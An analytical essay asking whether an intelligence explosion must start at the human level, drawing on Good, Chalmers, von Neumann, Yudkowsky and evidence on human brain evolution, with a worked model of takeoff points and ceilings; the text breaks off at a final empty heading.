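# Whether an intelligence explosion must begin at the human level

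## The argument for an intelligence explosion and its takeoff point

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems design more capable AI systems, which design more capable ones still, so that machine capability grows rapidly. Many writers call it the singularity, though that word can also mean any runaway acceleration of technology. The statistician I. J. Good put the argument for it into its standard form in the 1960s. The philosopher Thorstad counts David Chalmers, Nick Bostrom, Ray Solomonoff and Stuart Russell among those who have defended it since. The subject has become less remote as AI developers hand more of their own research to AI systems. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyzes that feedback loop mathematically.

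Many accounts start the intelligence explosion at the human level. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that human-level AI would lead quickly to something greater, and that machines and people would probably be evenly matched only briefly. Walsh (2016) quotes that passage in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* as an example of treating human intelligence as a tipping point, and disputes that view. Such a point is more precisely called the takeoff point, which is the lowest capability at which a designer can build something more capable than itself, so that the process can repeat. This definition does not mention humans, who enter the discussion through Good's argument.

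### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows.

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far outdoes every human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. Those machines can design better ones again, and human intelligence falls far behind.

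Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

There is a gap between steps 3 and 4, because a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, fills the gap by assuming that human beings built the machine. It is then no better than the best machine they can build. But it is better at design than they are, so it can build something better than their best, and therefore better than itself.

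The repaired argument requires the machine to be better than its makers at designing machines, and the human level matters only because the makers are human. The argument does not need the rest of Good's definition. A machine that was bad at law and poetry but better than its makers at designing machines would still get from step 3 to step 4. So if the argument is sound, surpassing every human at everything is enough for an explosion, but something much weaker might also be enough.

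Good's earlier statements tie the explosion less closely to human beings. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, wrote only that a machine that is "good enough" could design a better one, and that an explosion would clearly follow. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, and one with that of a baby Newton or better would cost only a small percentage more than that. People would then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor, at which point the explosion would begin.

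Good argued similarly in 1965 against B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because human brains are easier to make by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with ordinary human abilities would be uneconomical, but replied that it could probably be made ultraintelligent for twice the cost. He gave no calculation to support this guess about engineering costs. If it is right, machines will not stay at the human level for long, but it does not follow that self-improvement starts at that level.

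### Chalmers's version

Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises, so that a critic would have to say which one fails. He uses three labels. AI, in his sense, is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

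1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose long periods to keep the premises conservative. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, an energy shortage, a ban or unwillingness. Chalmers thought unwillingness and deliberate prevention were the most likely defeaters.

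Chalmers supports the first premise by appealing to brain emulation (a close simulation of a brain) and to the fact that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. For the second, he argues that engineers will probably reach AI by an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, while having children produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible. Human engineers can do all the improving in this step without the AI's help. The loop begins only with the third premise, where an AI+ designs its successor, the successor designs another, and so on up to AI++.

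That third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If one designer is 10% more intelligent than another, the best system it can design must be at least 10% more intelligent than the other's best. (Chalmers also gives a formal model, which replaces intelligence with any capacity that grows along with the ability to create systems that have it.)

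In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers describes a parody of the argument by a teacher in one of his audiences at Berkeley. It defines a superteacher as one who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is itself a kind of teaching, so superteachers can train better superteachers, and a "teaching explosion" follows. The parody has the same form as Good's argument and shows how much that argument depends on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers doubts that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who teach 10% better, so a defender of Good has to explain why designing machines is different. Chalmers was replying to 26 commentaries on his original paper, and he was mildly disappointed that none focused on proportionality, since he suspected that the prospects for a full explosion depended largely on it.

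Chalmers wrote that the loop could begin with a system far below human intelligence overall, rather than with AI+, if that system could improve itself or design something significantly better, and if its successors could do the same. He gave the theoretical example of Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites its own code when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Nobody had implemented one. He cautioned that human beings are the clearest case of a system able to amplify intelligence, and that it is not obvious that anything less intelligent can do it.

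Even with no war and no ban, the loop might fail to run. Chalmers lists three ways this could happen, which he calls structural obstacles:

- *Limits in intelligence space.* Human beings are already at or near the greatest intelligence possible.
- *Failure of takeoff.* Greater intelligence is possible, but human beings are not at a takeoff point and cannot create anything more intelligent than themselves.
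- *Diminishing returns.* Human beings can create something more intelligent than themselves, but the gains shrink from one generation to the next.

He thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious of these. In his example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. If the halving continued forever, the gains would compound to about 21%. Every generation would be better than the one before, but the total gain would be too small to count as an explosion.

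### Existence, location and ceiling

Discussions of "the threshold" often treat three questions as one: whether a takeoff point exists, where it lies, and how far growth continues after a system passes it.

The takeoff point might not exist. Hall, writing on self-improving programs, points out that the ability to build one's equal does not imply the ability to improve without limit. Suppose that humans, given enough time, can create an artificial mind as good as their own. That mind can create another as good as itself, and the series can continue forever without any mind being better than the one before. If designers at every level could build only their equals, there would be no takeoff point.

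If a takeoff point exists, it could lie below, at or above the human level. If it lies below, a system that is poor at most of what people do could set off the explosion. If it lies above, people could not reach it just by designing better machines. They would need another route, such as breeding exceptional men and women, which Good discussed in 1962 as the main hope if machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling. Walsh denies that human intelligence is a special tipping point but allows that some other level may be one.

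Bostrom uses a different marker, the stage at which much of the effort to improve an AI comes from the AI itself. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of part of his book *Superintelligence*, calls this the "crossover". A takeoff point depends only on what a designer can build, while the crossover also depends on how much work people are still contributing alongside the AI, so the two need not coincide.

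How far growth can go depends on the ceiling, the capability at which further improvement is impossible or no longer worthwhile. Its speed is a separate question. Walsh contrasts exponential growth, such as 2^t, which is finite at every moment, with a function such as 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. The second kind of growth is hard to achieve because, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it requires the time for each cycle of improvement to fall rapidly towards zero. Walsh and Chalmers both add that the choice of scale matters, because exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Calling growth an "explosion" therefore assumes a measure of intelligence that roughly agrees with ordinary judgements of who is more intelligent than whom.

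Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a simpler case, the speed explosion, in which only computing speed increases. He quotes a version that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. In it, computing speed doubles for every two years of designers' work, and machines equal to human designers take over the job. After two years their speed doubles, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The infinite series would take four years in total, though physical limits would cut it short. The calculation starts from human equivalence because human engineers set the two-year pace. Slower designers would have a longer first interval, but their series would also converge.

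Physical limits, such as the speed of light for signals inside a computer, and limits from computational complexity (the theory of how much computation a problem requires) mainly restrict how capable the best machine in the series could be. They don't determine which machine could begin the series. Chalmers sees little reason to think that human cognition is close to any such limit. Walsh agrees that there is no reason to put us near one, but also sees little reason to think the limits are necessarily far above us. Both views allow the takeoff point to be anywhere below the limits.

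A limit on how intelligent machines can become does not by itself determine where an intelligence explosion would begin. The exception is a limit at or barely above the human level, which would leave no room for an explosion to start there. If the limit is higher, the argument must also show that the facts that set it govern how hard each improvement is to find along the way, so that only designers above some level can find the next one.

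### Which human level

"Human level" has at least three meanings. Chalmers's AI matches an average person, while his AI+, like Good's ultraintelligent machine, must surpass the most intelligent person. Walsh complains that accounts of the singularity often don't make clear which meaning they intend, and suggests treating human intelligence as a range instead of a point.

In AI design, machines are better compared with the whole research workforce than with the average person or the best expert. The average person cannot design an advanced AI system at all, and the best expert does not do it alone. Each new generation of AI has come from many researchers building on one another's results. A machine equal to the best of them adds one more excellent researcher. To carry on without people, machines would have to match the whole workforce at designing AI, though they could be worse than an average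 person at many other tasks.

A large set of fast copies of an AI might equal the human research workforce even if no single copy surpassed the best human researcher. In his reply, Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thinks speed and population alone might produce something close to AI++, even if humans were already near the limit of what better algorithms could give. Good noted in 1962 that if machines communicated closely enough, whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition.

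Four arguments bear on whether any of these levels is the takeoff point. The contingency argument is that human intelligence is an accident of evolution under constraints such as head size, so there is no reason to expect a takeoff point there. Walsh's appeal to Copernicus and Darwin against human specialness is a version of this argument. The measurement argument is that tests built around human performance need not track the ability to design better AI, especially once developers optimise for them (an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people select or optimise for it). The complexity argument is that the difficulty of the design problem determines the takeoff point, and that this difficulty does not depend on how well people do at it. The physical argument is that energy, heat and the speed of light constrain brains and computers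 alike, and that nothing in those constraints makes the human brain a special case.

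## What makes a level of capability a takeoff point

The complexity and physical arguments both start from the difficulty of designing better machines. A simple function shows how that difficulty could determine where an intelligence explosion begins. Let x be the capability of a designer, which may be one machine, many machines or a human research workforce, and let f(x) be the capability of the best system it can build with fixed time and resources. The designer can build something better than itself if f(x) is greater than x, but if f(x) is less than x, even the best system it can build is worse than itself.

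The takeoff point is the capability at which f(x) rises above x, and the ceiling is the capability at which it falls back below x. Between the two, each system can build a better one that takes over the work, so capability goes from x to f(x), then to f(f(x)), and so on. For Hall's minds that can build only their equals, f(x) = x at every level, so there is no takeoff point.

### A worked example

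The following function is invented for illustration, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy and no data behind them:

f(x) = 4x² / (b + x²)

The number b stands for the difficulty of design, so a larger b means any given designer can build less. For a fixed b, weak designers achieve almost nothing, stronger ones achieve much more, and no designer can build anything that reaches a capability of 4. Apart from zero, f(x) equals x where x² − 4x + b = 0, so the two crossing points are 2 − √(4 − b) and 2 + √(4 − b).

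With b = 3, the takeoff point is 1 and the ceiling is 3. A designer at 1.1 builds a system at 1.15, which builds one at 1.22, which builds one at 1.33. In these steps, the distance above the takeoff point grows by about half each time. The seventh generation reaches 2.24 and the twelfth 2.96, and later ones get closer to 3 without reaching it. A designer at 0.9 can build a system at 0.85 at best. It has no reason to hand its work to a weaker successor, so progress stops.

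A change in the difficulty moves both points:

| Difficulty b | Takeoff point | Ceiling | Best system a designer at 2 can build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.29 |
| 3.75 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.06 |
| 4 | none | none | 2.00 |
| 5 | none | none | 1.78 |

As the difficulty of design, b, rises towards 4, the takeoff point and the ceiling move closer together, and at 4 they meet and disappear. A designer with a capability of 2 can then just match itself, and every other designer does worse. At b = 5, even the best-placed designer builds something about 11% worse than itself. The difficulty of design therefore determines whether there is a takeoff point and where it lies.

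The human level can now go on the same scale. Here it means the design ability of the whole human research workforce. Take b = 3 again and consider three possible positions for it:

- *Human level at 0.5.* People are below the takeoff point and cannot reach it just by designing the best machine they can. Self-improvement would have to start at twice the human level.
- *Human level at 2.* A machine slightly above 1, about half as capable as the workforce, can start the process. Starting from 1.1, its descendants pass the human level in the seventh generation.
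- *Human level at 2.9.* The process can still start just above 1, but it ends barely above the human level, because the ceiling is only about 3% higher.

The takeoff point is 1 in all three cases because the example's formula has no term for human ability. Anyone who thinks the takeoff point must be at the human level has to explain how human ability enters f, perhaps because machines learn from human work. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) regards the minimum intelligence for self-improvement as unknown. He argues that it would be about the human level, but he does not exclude a lower one. He also considers that people may not be intelligent enough for self-improvement, since they have access to their own DNA and still do not understand how it produces their intelligence.

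The example also simplifies by holding b constant, although design may get harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. It fixes the time and resources too. A designer that cannot improve on itself in a month might manage it in ten years or with more computers, so a takeoff point always depends on how much time and resources are available. A more realistic f might also cross the line several times. Progress would then stall at the first ceiling, and designers would need some other way to reach the next takeoff point. Chalmers discusses a similar worry, that small improvements to a human-like mind might lead to a local maximum, where any further small change makes the mind worse. He thinks this less likely because a mind can vary in so many ways, and because designers can also jump to a distant design that looks promising.

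### Chalmers's G and G′

Chalmers's formal version has the same structure. He lets G be a number that measures some capacity of a system, such as programming ability. G′(x) is then the highest value of G that system x can give to something it creates. In the notation above, G is x and G′ is f(x). He calls G self-amplifying relative to a system x if it meets two conditions:

1. G′(x) > G(x), so x can create something with more of the capacity than it has itself.
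2. Among the systems that descend from x, G′ grows at least in proportion to G.

The first condition puts x above the takeoff point. The second, the proportionality thesis, prevents the percentage gains from shrinking. If the first step multiplies G by δ, every later step multiplies it by at least δ. A first gain of 10% would therefore lead to a hundredfold increase within 49 generations.

Takeoff requires only the first condition. In the worked example with b = 3, designers can improve on themselves between 1 and 3, but the proportionality thesis holds only up to about 1.73, where the gain per generation peaks at 15%. After that, machines keep improving, but by smaller and smaller percentages. Chalmers needs proportionality to hold only for as many generations as it takes to get far beyond human beings.

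Chalmers begins his proof with humans as the first designers because he wants to show that people could start an explosion. But his definition applies to any system x, so he can say that the path need not start at the human level. In a footnote he mentions evolution, in which less intelligent systems indirectly produce more intelligent ones through reproduction, variation and selection. He sets it aside because he means creation in a more direct sense.

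Chalmers's model separates the capacity that grows, G, from the capacities people care about, H. The link between them can be loose, as long as a high enough level of G guarantees any given level of H. Programming ability could be G while scientific reasoning is H, and G could start to grow in a system that reasons badly about science. If the link failed altogether, programming ability would explode and nothing else of interest would follow. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle and considers the strength of such links an open question. So the first system past the takeoff point needs a high level of G, but its other abilities can be far from the human level.

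### Von Neumann's minimum complexity

The idea of a threshold between machines that can produce better machines and those that cannot is older than Good's argument. John von Neumann described such a threshold for automata that build other automata in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1948). He returned to it in lectures in December 1949, which appear in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

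Von Neumann started by observing that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. Any machine that builds another seems to need to contain a full description of the product as well as rules for assembling it, so each generation should be simpler than the last. But he also observed that living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and that over evolutionary time their descendants have become much more complicated.

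To resolve this, he described an automaton floating among a large supply of loose parts. It works as follows:

1. One component, A, builds any machine for which it receives a coded instruction.
2. A second component, B, copies instructions.
3. A controller, C, makes A build the machine, makes B copy the instruction, puts the copy into the new machine and releases it.
4. The automaton carries an instruction that describes A, B and C together.

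The automaton therefore builds another A, B and C and gives them a copy of their own instruction, so the offspring can reproduce too. A, B and C can exist before anyone writes the instruction that describes them, so the process is not circular. If the instruction also describes some further machine F, the automaton builds F as well. A random change to the part of the instruction that describes F creates a variant that still reproduces but builds something different.

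Von Neumann concluded that automata below some minimum complexity can build only simpler ones, while those above it can build others at least as complex as themselves. He wrote in the later lectures that above this critical size, synthesis, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts, assuming one or two dozen kinds of simple parts, such as idealized neurons and muscles. In the same lectures he put the human brain at about 10 billion neurons and the ENIAC, the largest computer of the time, at 20,000 vacuum tubes. By that count, his threshold was well above the ENIAC and far below the brain. But he called counting parts the crudest possible standard and said that nobody yet knew how to define or measure complication.

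Von Neumann's automaton builds machines but does not design them. He did not find it surprising that a machine could make something larger than itself, because somebody has to supply it with a correspondingly large instruction. New designs come from random changes to that instruction. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, explains that he was looking for the minimum complexity of machines that can evolve. Copying alone is trivial, since crystals do it without becoming more complex. An AI system that improves on itself has to work out the new instruction, and his estimate does not show how capable it must be to do that. But his case provides a threshold that depends on how a machine is organized and is unrelated to human intelligence.

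### The chain reaction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a comparison from nuclear physics in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) and, in more detail, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another fission.

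If k is below 1, each generation of neutrons is smaller than the one before, and the reaction dies out. A single neutron then leads to 1/(1 − k) neutrons in all, counting itself, which is about 1,667 when k = 0.9994. If k is above 1, the number grows until something stops it. Fermi raised k by pulling out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages. At each stage the neutron level rose and then settled, until the last stage brought k to 1.0006. The level then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold before Fermi shut the pile down.

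*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that smooth progress in AI does not rule out a sudden change in its results. It compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out when k, the neutron multiplication factor, is 0.9994 but grows when k is 1.0006. The difference is tiny, and nothing special happens to a uranium atom as k passes 1.

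For AI, k would be how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. In the worked example with b = 3 and a start at 1.1, each gain is at first about 1.5 times the one before. After the machines pass 2, the ratio drops below 1 and the gains shrink. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2008 that self-improvement would be less regular than a reactor. A programmer cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code repeatedly, so k could at best be a rough average over many different discoveries.

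The speed of the chain reaction depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that came out late, when fission products decayed. Without them k would have been 0.9946, and the reaction would have died out. If k had been 1.0006 from the immediate neutrons alone, the reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky applies the same distinction to AI. A system that has to wait for new chip factories before it can benefit from its own discoveries will improve slowly, even if each discovery leads to more than one other. A system that can rewrite its software or get more existing computers can reinvest much faster. The two cases correspond to different time budgets for f, so they may have different takeoff points.

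Yudkowsky sketches three outcomes. If k is well below 1, machines as able as von Neumann might be possible but not worth building, because the easy discoveries have already been made. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up an economy that was already growing exponentially. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the world economy would take between a month and a year to double. If fast reinvestment alone puts k far above 1, a single system could get far ahead of everyone else.

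The comparison does not show which of these outcomes to expect, and Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy. Fermi used a well-understood theory to calculate that the pile would reach k = 1 between its 56th and 57th layers, but nobody can do the corresponding calculation for AI. A reader of the 2008 post complained, rightly, it seems, that the story of the pile established nothing Hanson would have disputed. The pile is evidence that a process can change its behavior abruptly when one number passes 1, but finding the value of that number for AI research requires other evidence.

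### Shrinking gains

A designer can be above the takeoff point and still achieve little. Walsh argues, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, that an AI system might improve itself infinitely many times while its total improvement stays within a bound. In the simplest version of Chalmers's example of halving gains, which is a chain reaction with k = 0.5, the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and they never add up to more than 2.

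Yudkowsky gives a more extreme case in his scenario for k below 1. Suppose w units of work on self-improvement yield only log(w) units of improvement, which the system then adds to its next round of work. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round yields 6.908, the second yields 6.915, and later rounds add almost nothing.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott argued in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (2012) that Chalmers's proof is unsound because the series reaches a limit if each increase is exponentially smaller than the previous one. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition in the proof, which counts a system as the next in the series only if it exceeds its creator by at least a fixed amount δ. Infinitely many steps of at least that size cannot add up to a finite limit.

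The reply answers the objection to the logic but does not show that the steps will continue. Chalmers's definition excludes shrinking gains from the series, so if real gains shrink, the series ends when no system can build a successor that is better by δ. The argument therefore depends on the premise that there will always be such a successor. Chalmers derives this premise from the proportionality thesis and accepts that a critic can question it. McDermott did, on the ground that no method of improvement can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that he needs no such method, since more intelligent systems would find new ones. That is plausible, but it does not show that they would find them fast enough, which the proportionality thesis was supposed to establish.

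Yampolskiy replies to Walsh that shrinking gains can still add up without limit. His example is the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, whose sum eventually passes any number. He adds that the system's discoveries might become more valuable as it improves, in which case returns would not diminish.

He is right about the mathematics, but a total that grows without limit can grow extremely slowly. The harmonic series needs 31 terms to pass 4, 12,367 to pass 10, and more than 272 million to pass 20. If each term were one generation of machines and each generation took a month, the total would pass 4 in under three years but take about a thousand years to pass 10, which is too slow to call an explosion.

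In practice, a convergent series of gains can raise capability much faster than a divergent one. Suppose that the first improvement adds 10% of the starting capability and each later one is 99% as large as the one before. Capability then approaches 11 times its starting level, and 99% of the increase comes within about 460 generations. A harmonic series with the same first gain would need more than 10⁴³ generations to add 10 times the starting capability. Whether the gains have a finite sum is therefore a poor test of whether an explosion is possible. The total gain over the first few dozen or few hundred generations matters more.

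The time each generation takes matters just as much. If the harmonic gains came at intervals that shrank the same way (one year, half a year, a third of a year), capability would rise by a steady 1 unit a year. If the intervals halved each time, capability would pass every bound in under two years, at least until it reached physical limits.

Growth by a constant percentage is not necessarily an explosion either. A post on Princeton University's CITP Blog gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. The balance grows exponentially, but it takes about 70 years to double.

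### The choice of measure

All these calculations assume that capability has a numerical scale on which it makes sense to speak of a 10% gain. Walsh simply supposes that intelligence can be measured, and he defines the singularity as exponential growth on "an appropriate and reasonable scale". The words "appropriate and reasonable" do a lot of work, because a change of scale can turn one kind of growth into another. The table gives five generations of machines on three scales:

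| Generation | Capability x | Logarithm of x (base 2) | x/(1 + x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.94 |

In the second column, capability doubles every generation. A logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so each doubling adds 1 in the third column and the growth is linear. In the last column, the gains shrink and the total never reaches 1. All three scales rank the same machines in the same order, so if people knew only that order, they would have no reason to prefer one scale to another.

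The proportionality thesis depends on the scale in the same way. Suppose that every designer can build a system 10% more capable than itself. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, each successor is about 0.14 units better than its designer, which is a 14% gain for a designer at 1, 7% for one at 2 and 1.4% for one at 10. For the same machines, the thesis is true on the original scale and false on the logarithmic one. Chalmers accepts that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version of it, so he relies on measures that fit ordinary judgements. He also suggests fixing the target as a multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times, and requiring each step to increase intelligence by at least a certain ratio.

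The argument depends on intuitions about minds unlike any people have met. In his commentary on Chalmers, the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure humans devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about. This is a fair defence of the conclusion's importance, but it doesn't show that equal steps on a human-centred scale are equally hard for a machine to achieve.

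The takeoff point is less sensitive to the choice of scale. Whether a designer can build something better than itself depends only on how the two systems rank, so every scale that preserves the ranking gives the same answer. In the worked example with b = 3, switching to a base-2 logarithmic scale moves the takeoff point from 1 to 0 and the ceiling from 3 to 1.58, but both points still correspond to the same machines. The claim that a takeoff point exists, or that it lies below the human level, therefore requires only an agreed ranking of systems as designers. Claims that growth above it will be exponential or explosive also require a scale. One way to get one is to use quantities that already have units, as economists do when they estimate the returns to research by comparing doublings of software efficiency with doublings of research effort.

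## Why the human level may be an evolutionary accident

In the worked example, moving the human level up or down left the takeoff point where it was. The contingency argument gives a reason to expect the same in reality:

1. Human intelligence stopped where it did because large brains are costly to run, to grow and to give birth to, and because of when civilization began.
2. The takeoff point depends on how hard it is to design better machines.
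3. The costs of a large brain and the date of the first civilization have no known connection with how hard machines are to design.
4. So there is no reason to expect the takeoff point at the human level.

Walsh gives a shorter version, which he calls the "anthropocentric" argument. He places human intelligence on a spectrum from cockroach through mouse to human, and expects people to learn from AI that their place on it is not special, much as Copernicus showed for the earth's position and Darwin for human ancestry.

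The appeal to history is fairly weak. Past discoveries that humans are not special are a reason to doubt new claims that they are, but they don't show that a new claim is false. Humans are also the only species that has built a computer, though Walsh thinks that inferring a takeoff point at the human level from this fact assumes the conclusion. The contingency argument is stronger when it rests on biology, which offers an explanation of why human intelligence is at its current level.

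### What limited the human brain

According to *From fossils to mind* (2023), a review of brain evolution, the human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's body mass but uses 20% of daily energy intake. In children, at the age when connections between neurons form fastest, it accounts for more than 60% of the body's resting metabolism.

A brain's energy use rises roughly in proportion to its number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, compared six species of rodents and primates, including humans, and estimated that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40% among them. If human adults had twice as many neurons and the rest of the body used as much energy as it does now, the brain's share of the body's energy use would rise from 20% to a third, and people would need a fifth more food.

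The human brain has an average of 86 billion neurons, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024), and 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles much of reasoning and language. Gorillas and orangutans have about a third as many neurons in total, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. Elephants have much heavier brains than humans, but *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024) gives a range of 6 to 11 billion cortical neurons for large-brained animals such as whales and elephants, compared with 12 to 16 billion for humans.

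The human brain is an ordinary primate brain apart from its number of neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014) found that it follows the same scaling rules as the brains of other primates. It has the expected mass for its number of neurons and the expected ratio of cortical neurons to other neurons. The paper suggests that human ancestors had more neurons than other apes because they overcame an energy limit that still applies to the others.

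One proposal is that human ancestors got enough calories to support more neurons by cooking, which makes food easier to digest and gets more calories out of it. *Econeurobiology and brain development in children* reports that a gorilla, with about 30 billion neurons, has to eat about 8 hours a day to supply its brain, and that *Homo erectus* began using fire about 1.5 million years ago. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (2016) disputes the model behind this proposal. The model estimated how many calories early humans could find in an hour from data on ten other primates that eat mostly plants, and it left out the meat and fat that early humans probably added to their diet. The argument that the human level may be an accident holds on either account, because both make the number of neurons depend on what human ancestors could find to eat, which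 has nothing obvious to do with designing AI.

Birth may have set another limit. A baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, and many anthropologists have thought this is why human babies are born with brains less than a third of adult size. Others think the limit is the energy the mother can supply during pregnancy.

Neurons are also slow, rarely firing more than a few hundred times a second, while the transistors in a computer chip switch billions of times. Walsh warns that speed alone does not bring intelligence, since a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. But speed matters for the takeoff point, which depends on what a designer can build in a fixed time.

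In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) give further reasons why evolution might not favour greater intelligence. Improvements in intelligence can slow an animal's maturation, and the ability to learn is less useful to animals that tend to die young. Natural selection also acted on many traits unrelated to intelligence, such as the immune system's defences against parasites. So even where intelligence was useful, evolution was not maximizing it.

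All this supports the first premise only in broad terms, because neuron counts are a rough guide to intelligence. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody can properly justify the figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain, and that the true average could be from 61 to 99 billion. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) calls the evidence that neuron counts explain cognitive performance ambiguous, even for primates. In studies within a single species, researchers found the expected effect in guppies bred for different brain sizes but not in laboratory mice, and the evidence for people is mixed. Energy, and perhaps birth, probably limited the size of the human brain, but nobody knows how much more intelligent people would be without those limits.

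### The first-crossing argument

Humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, but the difference in what the two species have achieved is far greater. This suggests that there is a threshold between them, in which case the human position on Walsh's spectrum is not arbitrary.

Bostrom makes a claim of this kind in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a sentence that Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes* reproduces, he describes humans as probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". They filled that niche, he adds, because they got there first. The reasoning can go as follows:

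1. Cumulative culture, in which each generation learns what earlier ones discovered and adds to it, requires some minimum of intelligence.
2. Natural selection raises the intelligence of a species slowly.
3. Once a species passes the minimum, its culture develops much faster than its genes change.
4. So it will have a technological civilization before natural selection has taken it far above the minimum.

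Technology has advanced much faster than the human brain has evolved. *From fossils to mind* gives an average brain volume of about 600 cubic centimetres for *Homo habilis*, an early human species, and 1,350 for people today. That increase took roughly two million years. At the same average pace, the brain would have grown by about 0.3% in the 12,000 years it took people to go from the first crops to AI.

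The word "stupidest" may exaggerate how close people are to the minimum. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, which is long enough for brain volume to grow by about 8% at the average pace. People in Asia and the Americas also took up farming independently, thousands of years after their ancestors had separated. Their common ancestors therefore probably already had the necessary intelligence, and something else, such as a steadier climate or a denser population, determined when farming began.

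Writers on the intelligence explosion have mostly used this argument to show that there is room above the human level. Chalmers reports that McDermott, who doubted that a full explosion was possible, thought it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence for civilization were also the maximum possible. Chalmers agrees, and thinks it would be surprising if the minimum were even close to the maximum. These claims are about the maximum, but where an explosion can begin depends on whether the threshold for cumulative culture is also the threshold for designing better minds.

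The intelligence needed for cumulative culture may be nearly the same as the intelligence needed to design a more intelligent mind, at least for biological species with thousands of years available. No animal could design a mind in one lifetime without knowledge from earlier generations, so a biological species needs cumulative culture first. A species with such a culture can keep adding to its knowledge for as long as it survives. Given enough time, even one barely above the minimum for culture might learn to build something more intelligent than itself.

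The connection between the takeoff point and the threshold for culture is much weaker for machines, because an AI system does not have to start a civilization. It can learn from the records of an existing one, and engineers can copy everything it has learned into another machine. A system that could never have invented farming or writing might still be good at designing AI, so the takeoff point for machines could be lower than the threshold for culture.

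It could also lie above that threshold. A species that can accumulate knowledge may still be unable to solve every problem, even with unlimited time. Some problems might require a designer to keep more ideas in mind at once than any human can, and writing things down or dividing up the work might not fully make up for this. If humans are close to the minimum intelligence needed to start a civilization, it would not be very surprising if they could not finish some of the projects that a civilization makes conceivable.

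The argument also concerns individual brains, but the human level that matters for AI design is that of the whole research workforce. Human brains have changed little since the first farmers, yet people have gone from designing stone tools to designing computer chips. The workforce becomes more capable as knowledge accumulates, so even if individual brains are just above the threshold for culture, today's workforce need not be near the takeoff point.

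### What our existence shows about evolution

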